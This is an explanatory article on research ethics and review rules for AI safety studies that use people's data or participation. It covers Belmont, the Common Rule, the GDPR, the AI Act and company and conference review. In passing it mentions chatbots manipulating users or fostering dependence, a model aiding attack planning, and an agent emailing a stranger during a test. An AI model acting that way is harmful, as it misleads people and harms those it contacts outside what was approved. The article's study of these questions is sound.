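# Research ethics for AI safety studies that use people's data, conversations or participation

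## How AI safety research involves people, and what research ethics asks of it

Research ethics is the set of principles and rules for how researchers treat the people they study. It began in medicine and later spread to psychology and the social sciences. AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems might cause harm and how to prevent it. Most of its experiments run on software alone, but many of the harms happen to people. A chatbot might talk a user into a false belief, a companion app might make a lonely person dependent on it, or a model might help an amateur plan an attack. To learn whether AI does any of this, researchers must either use people's data or expose people to AI.

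Testing a model by itself doesn't settle whether it harms the people who use it. In *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) object that most safety evaluations grade a model's separate replies to prompts that researchers wrote. They imagine a college student who talks to an AI companion every day for several months. Every reply passes a standard safety test, but the student's decisions and attachments change in worrying ways. Labelling a reply "manipulative" doesn't show that it influenced anyone. To show that, researchers have to measure a change in a person. They therefore need to understand harmful dynamics "without exposing participants to those same harms", which Ibrahim and colleagues list among the field's open problems.

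Studies involving people are already common in AI research. About 9% of papers at AAAI and NeurIPS, two leading AI conferences, involved human data between 2021 and 2023, according to a count that Ibrahim and colleagues cite.

### Six kinds of contact

AI safety researchers come into contact with people in six main ways:

- Scraped posts: a team downloads a forum's old threads to build a tool that spots harassment.
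- Chat logs: a team reads stored conversations with a chatbot to see how often users lean on it for emotional support.
- Covert experiments: researchers slip AI-written comments into an online debate and measure whether the other people there change their minds.
- Recruited participants: volunteers attempt a risky planning task, half of them with an AI model to help and half without.
- Paid red-teamers: contractors spend their working day trying to provoke a model into behaving badly, so that its developer can fix the faults.
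- Strangers reached by AI agents: an agent, meaning an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal with tools such as email, writes to a real person in the middle of a test.

Only the recruited participants and the red-teamers can be expected to know that they are part of a study. The others may find out afterwards or not at all.

Researchers study people who don't know they are being studied as well as people who do, partly because each method answers different questions. Chat logs show what users really do, in numbers large enough to catch rare events. Ibrahim and colleagues describe one project that paired millions of ChatGPT conversations with repeated surveys of the users. But companies hold most of the logs, reading them raises serious privacy concerns, and they seldom show cause and effect. A controlled study can show causes, but it costs more and takes place in an artificial setting.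 Such trials are becoming more common, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for what it describes as an emerging field.

Researchers can also have a language model play the user in place of a person. Ibrahim and colleagues favour this where harm is hard to avoid, such as in studies of young people's use of AI or emotional attachment to it. They also warn that simulated users misrepresent marginalised groups and make them seem more uniform than they are. Researchers still have to check the simulation against real people, so this approach reduces the number of human subjects but still requires some.

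### Nuremberg and Tuskegee

The founding document of modern research ethics is the Nuremberg Code, a list of ten principles for research on people. American judges set out the principles at Nuremberg, where in 1946 and 1947 they tried 23 defendants, 20 of them physicians, over murderous experiments on concentration camp prisoners. The first principle makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential", and the ninth allows the subject to end the experiment.

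Shuster (1997), in *Fifty Years Later*, explains why traditional medical ethics wasn't enough. A patient trusts the doctor to act in the patient's interest. A researcher follows a protocol to test a hypothesis, even when that doesn't serve the subject's interest, so the same trust may be misplaced. The Nuremberg judges therefore gave subjects the means to protect themselves rather than relying on the investigator's good character. The trial also embarrassed the prosecution. Defence lawyers brought up American malaria experiments on prisoners, and the prosecution's own expert, physiologist Andrew Ivy, conceded that no written principles of research had existed anywhere before December 1946. When Shuster wrote, no nation had adopted the whole Nuremberg Code as law.

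The Code also did not stop a study that the US Public Health Service had been running since 1932. According to CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, the service enrolled 600 Black men in Alabama, 399 of them with syphilis, without informed consent, and told them that they were being treated for "bad blood". Penicillin became available in the late 1940s, but the investigators withheld it and kept examining the men until the story leaked to the public in 1972, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *The Tuskegee Syphilis Study (1932–1972)*. The study's purpose was to observe the natural course of a disease, but much of the harm came from deceiving the men and withholding treatment. That history is relevant when someone defends a study by saying that the researchers only observed.

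### The Belmont principles

In 1974 the US National Research Act created a commission to work out the principles that should underlie research on people. The commission published them in 1979 in the Belmont Report, which American regulators still treat as the ethical basis of their rules. The report contains three principles, each tied to a practical requirement.

Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, and protecting those who are less able to. In practice it requires informed consent, which means that a person freely agrees to take part after learning what the study is for, what will happen and what could go wrong. The commission split consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness, and a study can fail on any of them. A long form in legal English gives information without comprehension. A payment too large to refuse can make consent less than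 voluntary, and a sum that would be harmless for most people may be too much for someone in a desperate position. The commission proposed that researchers disclose what a "reasonable volunteer" would want to know. Because this person doesn't need the study for their own care, they may want to know considerably more about its risks than a patient would about a treatment.

The commission defined beneficence as an obligation to do no harm and to get the most benefit for the least harm. In practice, this requires researchers to weigh risks systematically against benefits, covering psychological, physical, legal, social and economic harm. The commission recognized that the two parts of the obligation can conflict, since "even avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful", and the learning may put someone at risk. That remark was about medicine, but AI safety researchers face the same problem.

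Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gets the benefits, so it requires fair selection of subjects. The commission told researchers to check whether they were picking a group for reasons connected with the problem under study or because its members were easy to reach or manipulate. Its American example was the Tuskegee syphilis study, which included only poor rural Black men although the disease was by no means confined to them. Online researchers face a milder form of the same temptation, because the forum whose posts are easiest to download is rarely the one that best fits the question.

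In a footnote, the commission declined to set any policy for "social experimentation" because the problems it raises might differ substantially from those of biomedical and behavioural research. The commission left the matter to a successor body and didn't define the term. An experiment on how AI-written argument shifts opinion in an online community could plausibly count as social experimentation.

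### Minimal risk and debriefing

Ethical review rules are less strict for studies that pose no more than minimal risk. *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines risk as minimal when the expected harm or discomfort is no more likely and no worse than what people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological tests. A questionnaire about music taste, for example, easily meets this definition.

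Comparing a study's risks with those of daily life makes an hour with a chatbot in a laboratory look like minimal risk almost by definition, because so many people talk to chatbots every day. But the study may be meant to find out whether that ordinary use is harmful. The definition also doesn't specify whose daily life counts.

Debriefing means telling participants afterwards what the researchers did and why, often with a chance to withdraw their data. It matters most when researchers withheld something at the start because disclosing it would have ruined the result. The Belmont commission allowed such withholding only if it is truly necessary, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan to debrief people where appropriate. It also warned against confusing studies that disclosure would invalidate with studies where it would only inconvenience the investigator.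 A debriefing can correct a false belief if the person reads it, but it comes too late for them to choose whether to take part.

### What a review board does with an application

An institutional review board (IRB), called a research ethics committee in many countries, is a committee that must approve research on people before it starts. American boards work under the Common Rule, a federal regulation that binds mainly federally funded research. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) sets out the procedure below in its *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018).

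The researcher submits a protocol describing the study's aim and procedures, along with the proposed consent form. Some studies are exempt, the regulation's term for those that fall in a listed low-risk category and don't need full review. Others qualify for expedited review if they fall in certain listed categories and carry no more than minimal risk. In an expedited review, the board's chair, or experienced members the chair picks, can approve the study or require changes without a meeting, but only the full board can reject it.

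A full board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no tie to the institution. The rules require general competence, so a board may lawfully review an AI study even if no member knows much about AI. The board can invite outside specialists, but they don't vote. Members with a conflict of interest can't take part in the review. Approval requires a majority of the members to attend and a majority of those present to vote in favour.

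To approve a study, the board has to find that:

- the design keeps risks to subjects as low as sound research allows;
- those risks are reasonable given the benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge;
- the selection of subjects is fair;
- the researcher will seek and document consent, unless the board properly waives either step;
- where appropriate, the plan protects subjects' safety, their privacy and the confidentiality of their data.

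The board then approves the study, requires changes or rejects it, and tells the researcher in writing. If it rejects the study, it must give reasons and let the researcher respond. Officials of the institution may still block a study that the board has approved, but they can't allow one to go ahead without the board's approval. After approval, the researcher must report unexpected problems and get the board's agreement before changing the study, unless the change is needed to remove an immediate hazard. If a study needed review by the full board, the board usually reviews it again at least once a year. The board can suspend a study that breaks the board's conditions or causes unexpected serious harm.

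These requirements can be fairly light for an ordinary AI study. *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), a study of human players against AI in cyber defence, went through expedited review at Rutgers University as minimal-risk research, and every participant gave informed consent. HHS is also considering a revision of the Common Rule that would widen exemptions for certain low-risk research, according to its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*.

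### Three questions for AI safety research

Critics objected to ethics review based on the medical model long before chatbot studies existed. *EthicAlly* (2025) summarizes some of their objections, including that biomedical frameworks are a poor fit for the looser designs of social science, that committees are often poorly prepared to judge qualitative work, and that compulsory review turns ethical thought into box-ticking. All of these problems also apply to AI safety research, which has some of its own. For instance, an AI agent may choose whom to contact while the experiment is running, so researchers cannot list those people in a protocol beforehand.

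A review board's authority over a study depends on whether it counts as research on human subjects, roughly living people whom a researcher studies through contact or through their identifiable private information. AI researchers differ on which studies count. For *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), outside raters read and scored a model's advice on fictional problems. The researchers took the study to a departmental ethics committee, disclosed the risks in a consent form, let people withdraw and paid £9 an hour. For *ReasoningShield* (2025), human experts read text, most of it from AI models, and labelled it for safety. *ReasoningShield* declared that it involved no human-subject research and marked the question about ethical approval as not applicable. That may well be right, since the experts were judging text and nobody was studying them, but the raters in both studies did similar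 work.

Consent can be hard to get in AI safety research. Researchers can't easily ask permission to use each of a million forum posts, and telling people that a commenter is a persuasion bot would make them an unfair test of the bot. Ethics boards can waive consent under set conditions, including minimal risk. People were already arguing fiercely about when boards should do this after Facebook altered its users' news feeds to study their emotions.

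A harm assessment under the Common Rule can miss some of the harms AI safety research causes and some of the people it affects. The Belmont commission recognised that research can affect families and society at large, but the Common Rule is narrower. HHS instructs boards to exclude "long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" from the risks, even though the importance of that knowledge still counts in the study's favour. A board reviewing an experiment on AI persuasion may therefore count what society will learn as a benefit, but may not count as a risk that a propagandist will learn it too. The approval criteria also concern only risks to subjects. Risks to "others" appear in the duty to report unexpected problems, which applies only after something has happened, such as an AI agent emailing a stranger.

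## Deciding whether the rules apply

Before considering how a review board would judge a study, someone has to work out whether the Common Rule covers it by answering five questions. Is the project research? Does it have human subjects? If it only uses existing information, is that information private and identifiable? Does an exemption apply? Does the rule bind the organisation running the study?

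Many AI studies don't need a full review. Iris Jenkins of Virginia Tech said at a workshop that many AI projects won't readily fit the definition of human-subjects research, and that many of those that do may be exempt. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that oversees the rule, held the workshop and summarised it in *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024).

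### Is it research?

The Common Rule text that HHS publishes defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The word "designed" makes the test depend on what the investigators set out to do. Jenkins gave the example of a study that feeds people one meal in front of a television and one without it, to see whether they eat more. That is research whether or not anyone publishes it. A company that checks whether its new chatbot crashes more often than the old one is not doing research under this definition, because it only wants to learn about its own product.

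Plenty of work at AI companies falls between those two. The technology blog Techdirt took up the problem after Facebook's news-feed experiment. Its article *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* argued that Facebook was trying to improve its service, and that generalisable knowledge was at most a by-product. It warned that, on a broader reading, a website would need a review board before it could try out two headlines on its readers.

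That objection is good when applied to headlines but weaker for the Facebook experiment, which the company ran with Cornell researchers and published in a scientific journal. The definition also includes "testing and evaluation", so calling a project a product test doesn't take it outside the rule. General knowledge doesn't have to be the project's only aim either. If a chatbot company plans from the start to publish what it learns about emotional dependence, the project seems to meet the definition even if it also has a commercial purpose.

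The rule also lists activities that don't count as research, including journalism about particular people and authorised operational work in support of defence or national security. Each agency decides for itself what belongs in the national security category, so a government team that tests whether a model helps attackers might not have to answer the next question.

### Is there a human subject?

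A living individual is a human subject if an investigator obtains information about them through intervention or interaction and then studies it. They are also a human subject if the investigator uses identifiable private information about them, even without ever meeting them.

Someone who takes part in an experiment is a human subject even if the researcher never learns their name, because intervention is enough. People often miss this and conclude that anonymous data means no human subjects, which is true only of existing data. Besides physical procedures, HHS counts "manipulations of the subject or the subject's environment" for research purposes as intervention, a description that fits changing a chatbot's personality or reordering a news feed.

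The words "about whom" plausibly exclude the experts who labelled text for *ReasoningShield*. If the team had analysed how the experts' politics affected their labels, the experts would have been subjects. It is harder to decide whether paid red-teamers are subjects, or strangers who get an email from an AI agent under test.

### Is the information private and identifiable?

If a study only uses existing information, the people behind it are subjects only if the information is both private and identifiable.

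Information is private if it concerns behaviour in a setting where a person can reasonably expect not to be observed or recorded. It is also private if the person gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect that it won't become public, as with a medical record. A conversation with a chatbot seems to fit the second description, although the company's terms of service may weaken that expectation. A post on a forum that anyone can read generally fits neither. A post in a support group that requires an account is somewhere in between.

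The definition depends on what people can reasonably expect, but users and researchers have different expectations. Jessica Vitak, an information scientist at the University of Maryland, told the OHRP workshop that in her experience people who use social media don't think of their data as public. In *Considerations for IRB Review of Research Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2022), HHS's advisory committee on human research protections (SACHRP) cautioned against assuming that the traditional meanings of "private" and "public" still apply online, because people now have to share formerly private information there to take part in ordinary life.

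Information is identifiable if the investigator knows whose it is or if the person's identity "may readily be ascertained". This standard is lenient enough that even a person's genome sequence doesn't count as readily identifiable once someone has removed the name, address and other identifiers attached to it (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The rule doesn't cover research on such material.

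AI makes the identifiability standard harder to defend. Benjamin Silverman, who chairs review boards at the hospital group Mass General Brigham, told the OHRP workshop that pattern-matching across datasets can now re-identify records stripped of every identifier. He argued that identifiability is a continuum and that removing names may give "a false sense of security". The 2018 rule partly provided for this by requiring federal agencies to reconsider the meaning of "identifiable" within a year and at least every four years after that, and to assess which techniques produce identifiable information. In 2022 HHS's committee was still urging the department to carry out these reviews.

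The word "generates" in the definition of a human subject deserves more attention from AI researchers. Since 2018, a person has also been a human subject if the investigator generates identifiable private information about them. Suppose a safety team wants to know whether a language model can work out who wrote a set of chat logs without names. At the start, the study may not involve human subjects. If the model succeeds, the team has generated identifiable private information and has human subjects it never planned for. It is therefore sensible to take such a study to a review board before running it.

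### Is the study exempt?

Exempt research still counts as research with human subjects. It falls in one of eight listed categories, and three of them matter most for AI safety.

The first exemption covers surveys, interviews and observation of public behaviour. A study qualifies if the researcher records the answers so that nobody can readily identify the participants, or if disclosing the answers wouldn't reasonably expose participants to legal trouble or damage their finances, job prospects or reputation. A study that fails both conditions can still qualify after a limited review of its privacy protections. The exemption covers research that "only" includes these procedures, so a survey that also tries to change people's minds needs another exemption.

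The relevant exemption will usually be the one for benign behavioural interventions. According to SACHRP's *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017), it is meant for research where board review would add little protection. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have a significant lasting adverse effect. The researcher must also have no reason to think participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. The regulation's examples are playing an online game, solving puzzles under different noise conditions and dividing a small sum of cash with someone else. The researcher must also meet one of the three conditions on identification and disclosure that apply to surveys.

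Several further limits matter for chatbot studies:

- Participants must be adults, so an experiment on teenagers and companion apps can't use this exemption.
- They must agree beforehand to the intervention and to the data collection. A covert field experiment therefore fails at once, however mild it is.
- If the researcher deceives participants about the nature or purpose of the study, they must have agreed in advance to being unaware or misled. A consent form can tell people that it leaves out some details of the study. It can't simply give a false purpose and reveal the truth at the end.

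Safety studies can also be hard to classify as "harmless." Reading one AI-written argument about a tax policy is probably harmless, but researchers testing whether a chatbot makes people emotionally dependent can hardly assume at the outset that it won't.

The remaining category is secondary research, meaning research on data first collected for another purpose. Using identifiable private information is exempt if it is "publicly available", no matter how sensitive it is, whether the researcher keeps the names or whether the people would mind. Using information that isn't public is exempt if the researcher records it without identifiers, doesn't contact the people and won't re-identify them. HHS's committee called the use of this exemption for social media posts and supposedly de-identified medical records "particularly problematic", because the exemption's drafters weren't thinking of AI.

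Researchers shouldn't decide for themselves that they are exempt. Maryland Attorney General (2002) quotes federal advice from 1995 that institutions should have a clear policy on who decides, and that investigators "should not have the authority" to decide independently. Many AI companies have no office that could make the decision for them.

### Does the rule bind the organisation?

The Common Rule applies to research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. Taking place in the United States or being able to hurt someone isn't enough to bring research under the rule. It therefore usually doesn't cover experiments that an AI company pays for and runs on its own users. Social Science Space's *On the Ethics of Facebook and Drawing the Right Conclusions* (2014) identified the apparent absence of any regulator with jurisdiction as the real controversy over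 the Facebook experiment.

According to *The Facebook study and the Common Rule*, President Clinton and the federal committee that investigated Cold War radiation experiments both favoured closing the gap by extending the rule to all research on people. The prevailing view has been that this would be cumbersome and hard to enforce, especially since most of the studies it would add are closer to surveys than to clinical trials. That argument was more convincing when private companies' studies were mostly surveys than it is now that a company can change how a chatbot talks to millions of people overnight.

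A private company's research can still come under the rule or similar requirements. The rule applies if the study receives federal money. A company that tests a chatbot as a medical treatment may come under the Food and Drug Administration's separate rules on human subjects. The other main sources of such requirements are university partners, journals and state law.

Many universities apply the Common Rule to all their research with human subjects, whoever pays for it, so an academic co-author may bring a company's project before a review board, though the board may not review all of it. James Grimmelmann, a law professor then at the University of Maryland, complained that academics could escape their obligations by "IRB laundering", or letting a private company do the part of the work that would need approval. In a passage that Techdirt quotes, Grimmelmann also points out that many academic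 journals require compliance with the Common Rule for everything they publish. That gives editors some leverage, but only after the experiment is over, and a company can avoid it by posting its results on its own website instead.

### Maryland's law

Since 2002, Maryland has required all research using human subjects to follow the federal regulations, even where those regulations limit their own scope (FindLaw, *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2002*). The state's Attorney General explained in a letter to the governor that the law would cover research left out by federal funding rules. It would also keep the federal exemptions, so a Maryland researcher with an exempt survey gained no new duties.

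In 2014 Grimmelmann and a colleague, Leslie Meltzer Henry, sent a ten-page letter to Maryland's attorney general, Doug Gansler, accusing Facebook and the dating site OkCupid of "blatant violation of Maryland law", as MediaPost reported. OkCupid had deliberately misinformed some users about how compatible they were with potential dates. The letter argued that both companies had done research on people, including some in Maryland, without telling them they were in a study or letting them opt out. Both companies denied wrongdoing, according to UM Carey Law's *Was Facebook's Secret Experiment Illegal?*, and Facebook replied that the law didn't apply to it. Gansler said his office would review the allegations, as CBS News' *Md. To Review OKCupid, Facebook Consumer Studies* reported.

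The dispute is about what counts as research and where it takes place. Maryland uses the federal definition of research, so even without the funding condition, the law covers a platform's experiment only if it is "designed" to produce generalisable knowledge. Grimmelmann's argument that these experiments meet the definition is stronger for a published experiment, while Techdirt's argument that they don't is stronger for an ordinary product test. The state's Attorney General describes the law as covering all research "conducted in Maryland", and it isn't obvious that a company in California conducts research in Maryland just because some of its users live there.

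Enforcement is also limited. The attorney general can ask a court to stop unlawful research unless a federal agency has decided that the matter doesn't warrant an investigation, according to the 2005 text in Justia's *Maryland Health*. An order to stop is also of little use against an experiment that lasted a week and came to light two years later.

In a later academic article, summarised in AcaWiki's *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, Grimmelmann argues more broadly that agreeing to a platform's terms of service isn't informed consent, and that the Common Rule should cover corporate research on social media users. Grimmelmann also suggests treating undisclosed experiments as a deceptive trade practice, which would give the Federal Trade Commission power over them whether or not the company is doing science.

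### How Europe differs

The European Union has no single counterpart to the Common Rule, so national laws, funders and institutions determine which studies need review by an ethics committee. But the EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to both companies and universities, whoever pays for the research. It also covers organisations outside the EU that offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour.

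The GDPR relaxes some of its rules for researchers. They need a legal basis for using personal data, but consent is only one of the six available. Article 5 treats scientific research as compatible with the purpose for which the data were first collected, if the researchers adopt the safeguards in Article 89, such as using no more data than they need and replacing names with codes where possible. Researchers who get people's data from another source normally have to inform those people. Article 14 lifts that duty if informing them would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but the researchers must then protect them in other ways, such as by publishing a notice.

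Article 9 of the GDPR forbids the use of sensitive data, including data on health, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. One exception covers scientific research that has a basis in EU or national law. Another covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". This second exception is narrower than the similar American exemption for publicly available information, because the person the data is about must have made it public. It doesn't cover a man's post about his sister's illness, for example. Even when the exception applies, the researcher still needs a legal basis and must comply with the rest of the GDPR.

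European law also treats coded data differently. Data are pseudonymous when someone has replaced the names with codes but a key still exists. They remain personal data for the company that holds the key. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that whether they are personal data for another recipient depends on whether that recipient has reasonable means of identifying the people. A laboratory that receives coded chat logs may therefore fall outside the GDPR even though the company that sent them does not. This will seldom be true of logs in which users give their names and employers, because those details can identify them.

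The EU's AI Act adds its own consent rules for a small group of studies. The Act excludes AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also excludes research and testing before a system goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. Articles 60 and 61 govern real-world tests of "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. The developer must submit a testing plan to a public authority and obtain informed consent from participants, with a narrow exception to the consent rule for law enforcement. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask for their data to be deleted. The developer must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions about them.

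These are much the same protections an American board would ask for, and they bind private companies. But an ordinary chatbot isn't on the high-risk list, so the Act's consent rules usually wouldn't apply to a company comparing two chatbot personalities. The list does include systems intended to influence how people vote, so the rules could cover some persuasion experiments.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

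Little has changed that affects the five questions. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described the 2018 definition of identifiable information as current, and noted that AI and large stores of health data had renewed doubts about the rule's protections. The revision that HHS is considering could change more. Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, a critical newsletter article from September, quotes the department's aim to "redirect protective measures toward high-risk activities" and reports that it wants to redefine "undue influence". HHS had not published the proposal when Gill wrote. If the revision widens the exemptions, more AI studies would avoid a full review.

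New US guidance on AI mostly concerns researchers who use AI as a tool. University of Maine's *New NIH Guidance on Use of AI* (2026) describes reminders from the National Institutes of Health about using AI in grant applications and research. In August the federal Office of Research Integrity explained how existing misconduct rules apply to generative AI, according to Ankura's *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI's New AI Guidance*. Neither piece of guidance covers when a person whose data trains or tests a model is a human subject.

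European bodies came closer to addressing the question. *Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards* reports that the European Data Protection Board issued guidance relevant to AI research in April 2026. In May, a forum of EU member states and research organisations published a third version of its non-binding guidelines on generative AI in research.

### Four invented studies

Suppose a university applies the Common Rule to all its research. One of its teams builds a benchmark from posts on an open depression forum, to test whether models recognise users at risk of suicide. Another gets 200,000 chat logs from a company that has replaced the usernames with codes and kept the key. A third pays 2,000 adults to read an argument written by either a person or an AI, then asks their opinion. A chatbot company, using its own money, gives its chatbot a warmer personality for half of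 its users for a month and measures how much they talk to it.

| Study | Research? | Human subjects? | Exempt? | Likely result in the US | In the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark from public forum posts | Yes | Probably not, because anyone can read the posts | If the posts do count as private, yes, as publicly available data | No full review | GDPR applies, with stricter rules for health data |
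| Analysis of pseudonymous chat logs | Yes | Only if the team can readily tell who the users are | Yes, if the team records no identifiers, contacts nobody and re-identifies nobody | Usually no full review | GDPR binds the company, and the team too if it can reasonably identify users |
| Company's test of two chatbot personalities | Disputed if the aim is only to pick a product, yes if the company designed it to produce general findings | Yes, if it is research, because the company changes the users' environment | No, because users didn't agree beforehand and a month isn't brief | No review, unless a university partner, federal money or state law brings it in | GDPR applies, but usually not the AI Act's consent rules |
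| Online survey experiment | Yes | Yes | Probably, as a benign behavioural intervention, if participants agree in advance to any deception | Someone other than the researchers confirms the exemption | GDPR applies if the answers are identifiable, along with local ethics rules |

The American results are nearly the opposite of what most people would expect. The company may not have to ask anyone, although it does the most to people, for the longest time and without telling them. The survey team has to submit its plans to someone, even though its participants know they are in a study and can close the browser whenever they like.

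The studies in the first two rows could still hurt people. "Not human-subjects research" means only that a board has no authority over them under the Common Rule. If the depression benchmark reprints posts word for word, a reader may be able to trace one to its author, and that risk is the same whether or not the post was legally private. The chat logs may contain confessions that users would not have typed had they expected a researcher to read them. At the OHRP workshop, Jenkins noted that people whose data researchers combine in this way may face risks they never consented to.

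HHS's committee reached much the same conclusion about AI research in general, which it called "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective". The committee thought that even a study that needed review would get limited scrutiny. It expected that a board would probably treat the study as minimal risk and waive consent, and that most boards would take the instruction to ignore long-range effects to mean they can't consider harm to groups, such as profiling. Depression forum users could suffer that kind of harm if an insurer used the benchmark to build a tool for spotting people like them.

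## Finding someone to review the study, and what reviewers can see

University researchers who conclude that a study needs ethical review can usually ask their university's IRB to do it, but researchers elsewhere may have nobody to ask.

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Only three of the interviewees worked outside academia, one at a company and two at non-profits. Three interviews are limited evidence about either sector, but all three people said the lack of formal ethics review was an obstacle to research with people, especially risky research. One of them, a policy manager at a non-profit, works around this by funding student fellowships at universities, which already have ethics boards.

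In principle there are five kinds of reviewer. One is the commercial IRB, a private firm that reviews other people's studies for a fee.

| Reviewer | Who decides | When | Power to stop a study | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University IRB | A committee, mostly of university staff | Before the study starts | Can refuse approval or suspend the study | Effects on society, and work that nobody submits |
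| Commercial IRB | A committee that the firm convenes | Before the study starts | The same if the Common Rule applies, otherwise only what the client agrees to | The same, and clients who take a rejected study elsewhere |
| Company panel | Employees, sometimes with outside advice | Before the study, if staff refer it | Whatever management allows | Product tests that nobody at the company calls research |
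| Funder's review | The funder's staff or an expert panel | Before the money arrives | Can withhold the grant | Studies with other funding, and later changes of plan |
| Conference ethics process | The programme committee, with advice from ethics reviewers | After the study is over | Can only reject or withdraw the paper | Work that researchers publish elsewhere or not at all |

### Universities, non-profits and independent researchers

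An IRB at an American university has the clearest power, because nobody at the university can overrule its rejection of a study that the Common Rule covers. Committees in other countries can have less power. The University of Zurich committee that reviewed the 2025 Reddit persuasion experiment, for example, could only advise.

Even a strong board can judge only the studies submitted to it, and splitting a project in two can remove the need for review. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (2022) gives an example involving crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. One team collects data about the workers and publishes an anonymous version without analysing it. The same team or another one then analyses the published data. Under some universities' policies, neither half needs review, although a single study doing both would.

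A non-profit can set up its own review board. Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), which runs field trials of anti-poverty programmes, has done this and requires a US board or a similar one to review all its projects, according to its *IRB Frequently Asked Questions*. This makes sense for an organisation that mainly studies people. An AI safety group that runs one such study a year is more likely to find a university co-author or pay a commercial board.

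Independent researchers have the same two choices. Commercial boards do much of their work on drug trials, so they may be unfamiliar with studies of chatbot persuasion. They are also paid by the people whose studies they review. In *Human Subjects Research* (2009), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that it had tested the system by sending three boards a protocol for a surgical gel that didn't exist. Two boards rejected it and one approved it. Researchers who aren't legally required to get approval can also ignore a rejection.

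Some funders review ethics too. The European Commission screens research proposals for ethical problems before it signs a grant, and it can attach conditions. The screening covers non-profits and companies as well as universities, but only when they apply for its funding.

Researchers with none of these options can still ask colleagues to review the study. NeurIPS (2026) tells authors to follow their institution's review process and accepts an informal equivalent, such as peer review, where no formal process exists. A colleague may well notice that a consent form is confusing. But friends who review each other's work have little reason to reject a study, and their objections aren't binding.

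### Company panels since 2014

Facebook set up the best-known company panel after the outcry over its news-feed experiment. In October 2014 its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, announced that research on particular groups, or on deeply personal matters such as emotions, would get an enhanced review before it began. The panel included senior researchers and staff from the engineering, legal, privacy and policy teams.

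Two Facebook employees, Jackman and Kanerva (2016), gave a fuller account in *Evolving the IRB*. A manager looked at each proposal first and sent the harder ones to a wider group. Reviewers considered the study's possible benefits and harms, how it protected people's information and whether it was consistent with users' expectations. The last is a good test for a platform, and the Common Rule has no direct equivalent. But employees made the decisions, and Facebook didn't routinely publish them, so outsiders couldn't tell how often the group refused a proposal.

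Members of an internal panel know the product and can see data that no university board could get, but they work for an organisation that may not want to know what a study would find. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, point out that technology companies' researchers work with little outside scrutiny, usually under non-disclosure agreements, and need permission to publish. The paper cites four employees of Meta, Facebook's parent company, who told Congress that Meta had hidden research on risks to children. The employees also alleged that lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data about children using virtual-reality headsets. Meta has said that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. Privacy is a good reason for a review panel to limit data collection, but a company can also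 use it as an excuse to avoid finding evidence of harm.

Several companies that build AI have some form of ethics review for research with people. Microsoft's research division has its own IRB. Google DeepMind has a Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee, which reviewed *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler and colleagues, 2024), a study in which thousands of people in Britain tried out an AI mediator. OpenAI has relied on a partner's board for a study it ran with the MIT Media Lab in 2025. MIT's IRB approved the four-week trial, which had nearly 1,000 participants and examined how using ChatGPT affects people emotionally.

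All three examples concern people who signed up for a study. Companies say much less about who, if anyone, reviews an experiment on ordinary users, such as giving half of them a more flattering chatbot. OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have published anything as detailed as Facebook's 2016 account about such experiments. They may have careful internal procedures, but users can't find out whether they do.

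### The NeurIPS checklist and what "N/A" can hide

A conference reviews a study after the participants have taken part. It can still influence later studies, because researchers want to publish and will learn what it requires.

NeurIPS has asked authors to consider ethics since 2021 and adopted a code of ethics in April 2023, according to its *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024). Authors also have to attach a checklist, which NeurIPS (2026) publishes with accepted papers. Question 15 covers whether the paper describes the risks to participants, whether the researchers disclosed those risks to them, and whether an IRB or an equivalent body approved the work. Authors give a single answer of "Yes", "No" or "N/A" for all three, with a sentence or two of justification. "No" and "N/A" are generally not grounds for rejection.

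In the general instructions, "N/A" means either that the question is not applicable or that the information is not available, but the guidance on question 15 reserves it for papers with neither crowdsourcing nor human subjects. A reader who sees only "N/A" can't tell whether a study involved no people, whether people took part but the authors decided they weren't subjects, or whether the authors didn't know.

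*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method of training models to refuse harmful requests, answered "N/A" on its checklist. The study recruited nobody and took all its prompts from public datasets, so the answer is probably right. But one of those datasets, WildJailbreak, uses attack tactics that its creators found by mining real users' conversations with chatbots, as they explain in *WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang and colleagues, 2024). The *THINKSAFE* checklist doesn't show this indirect use of people's conversations.

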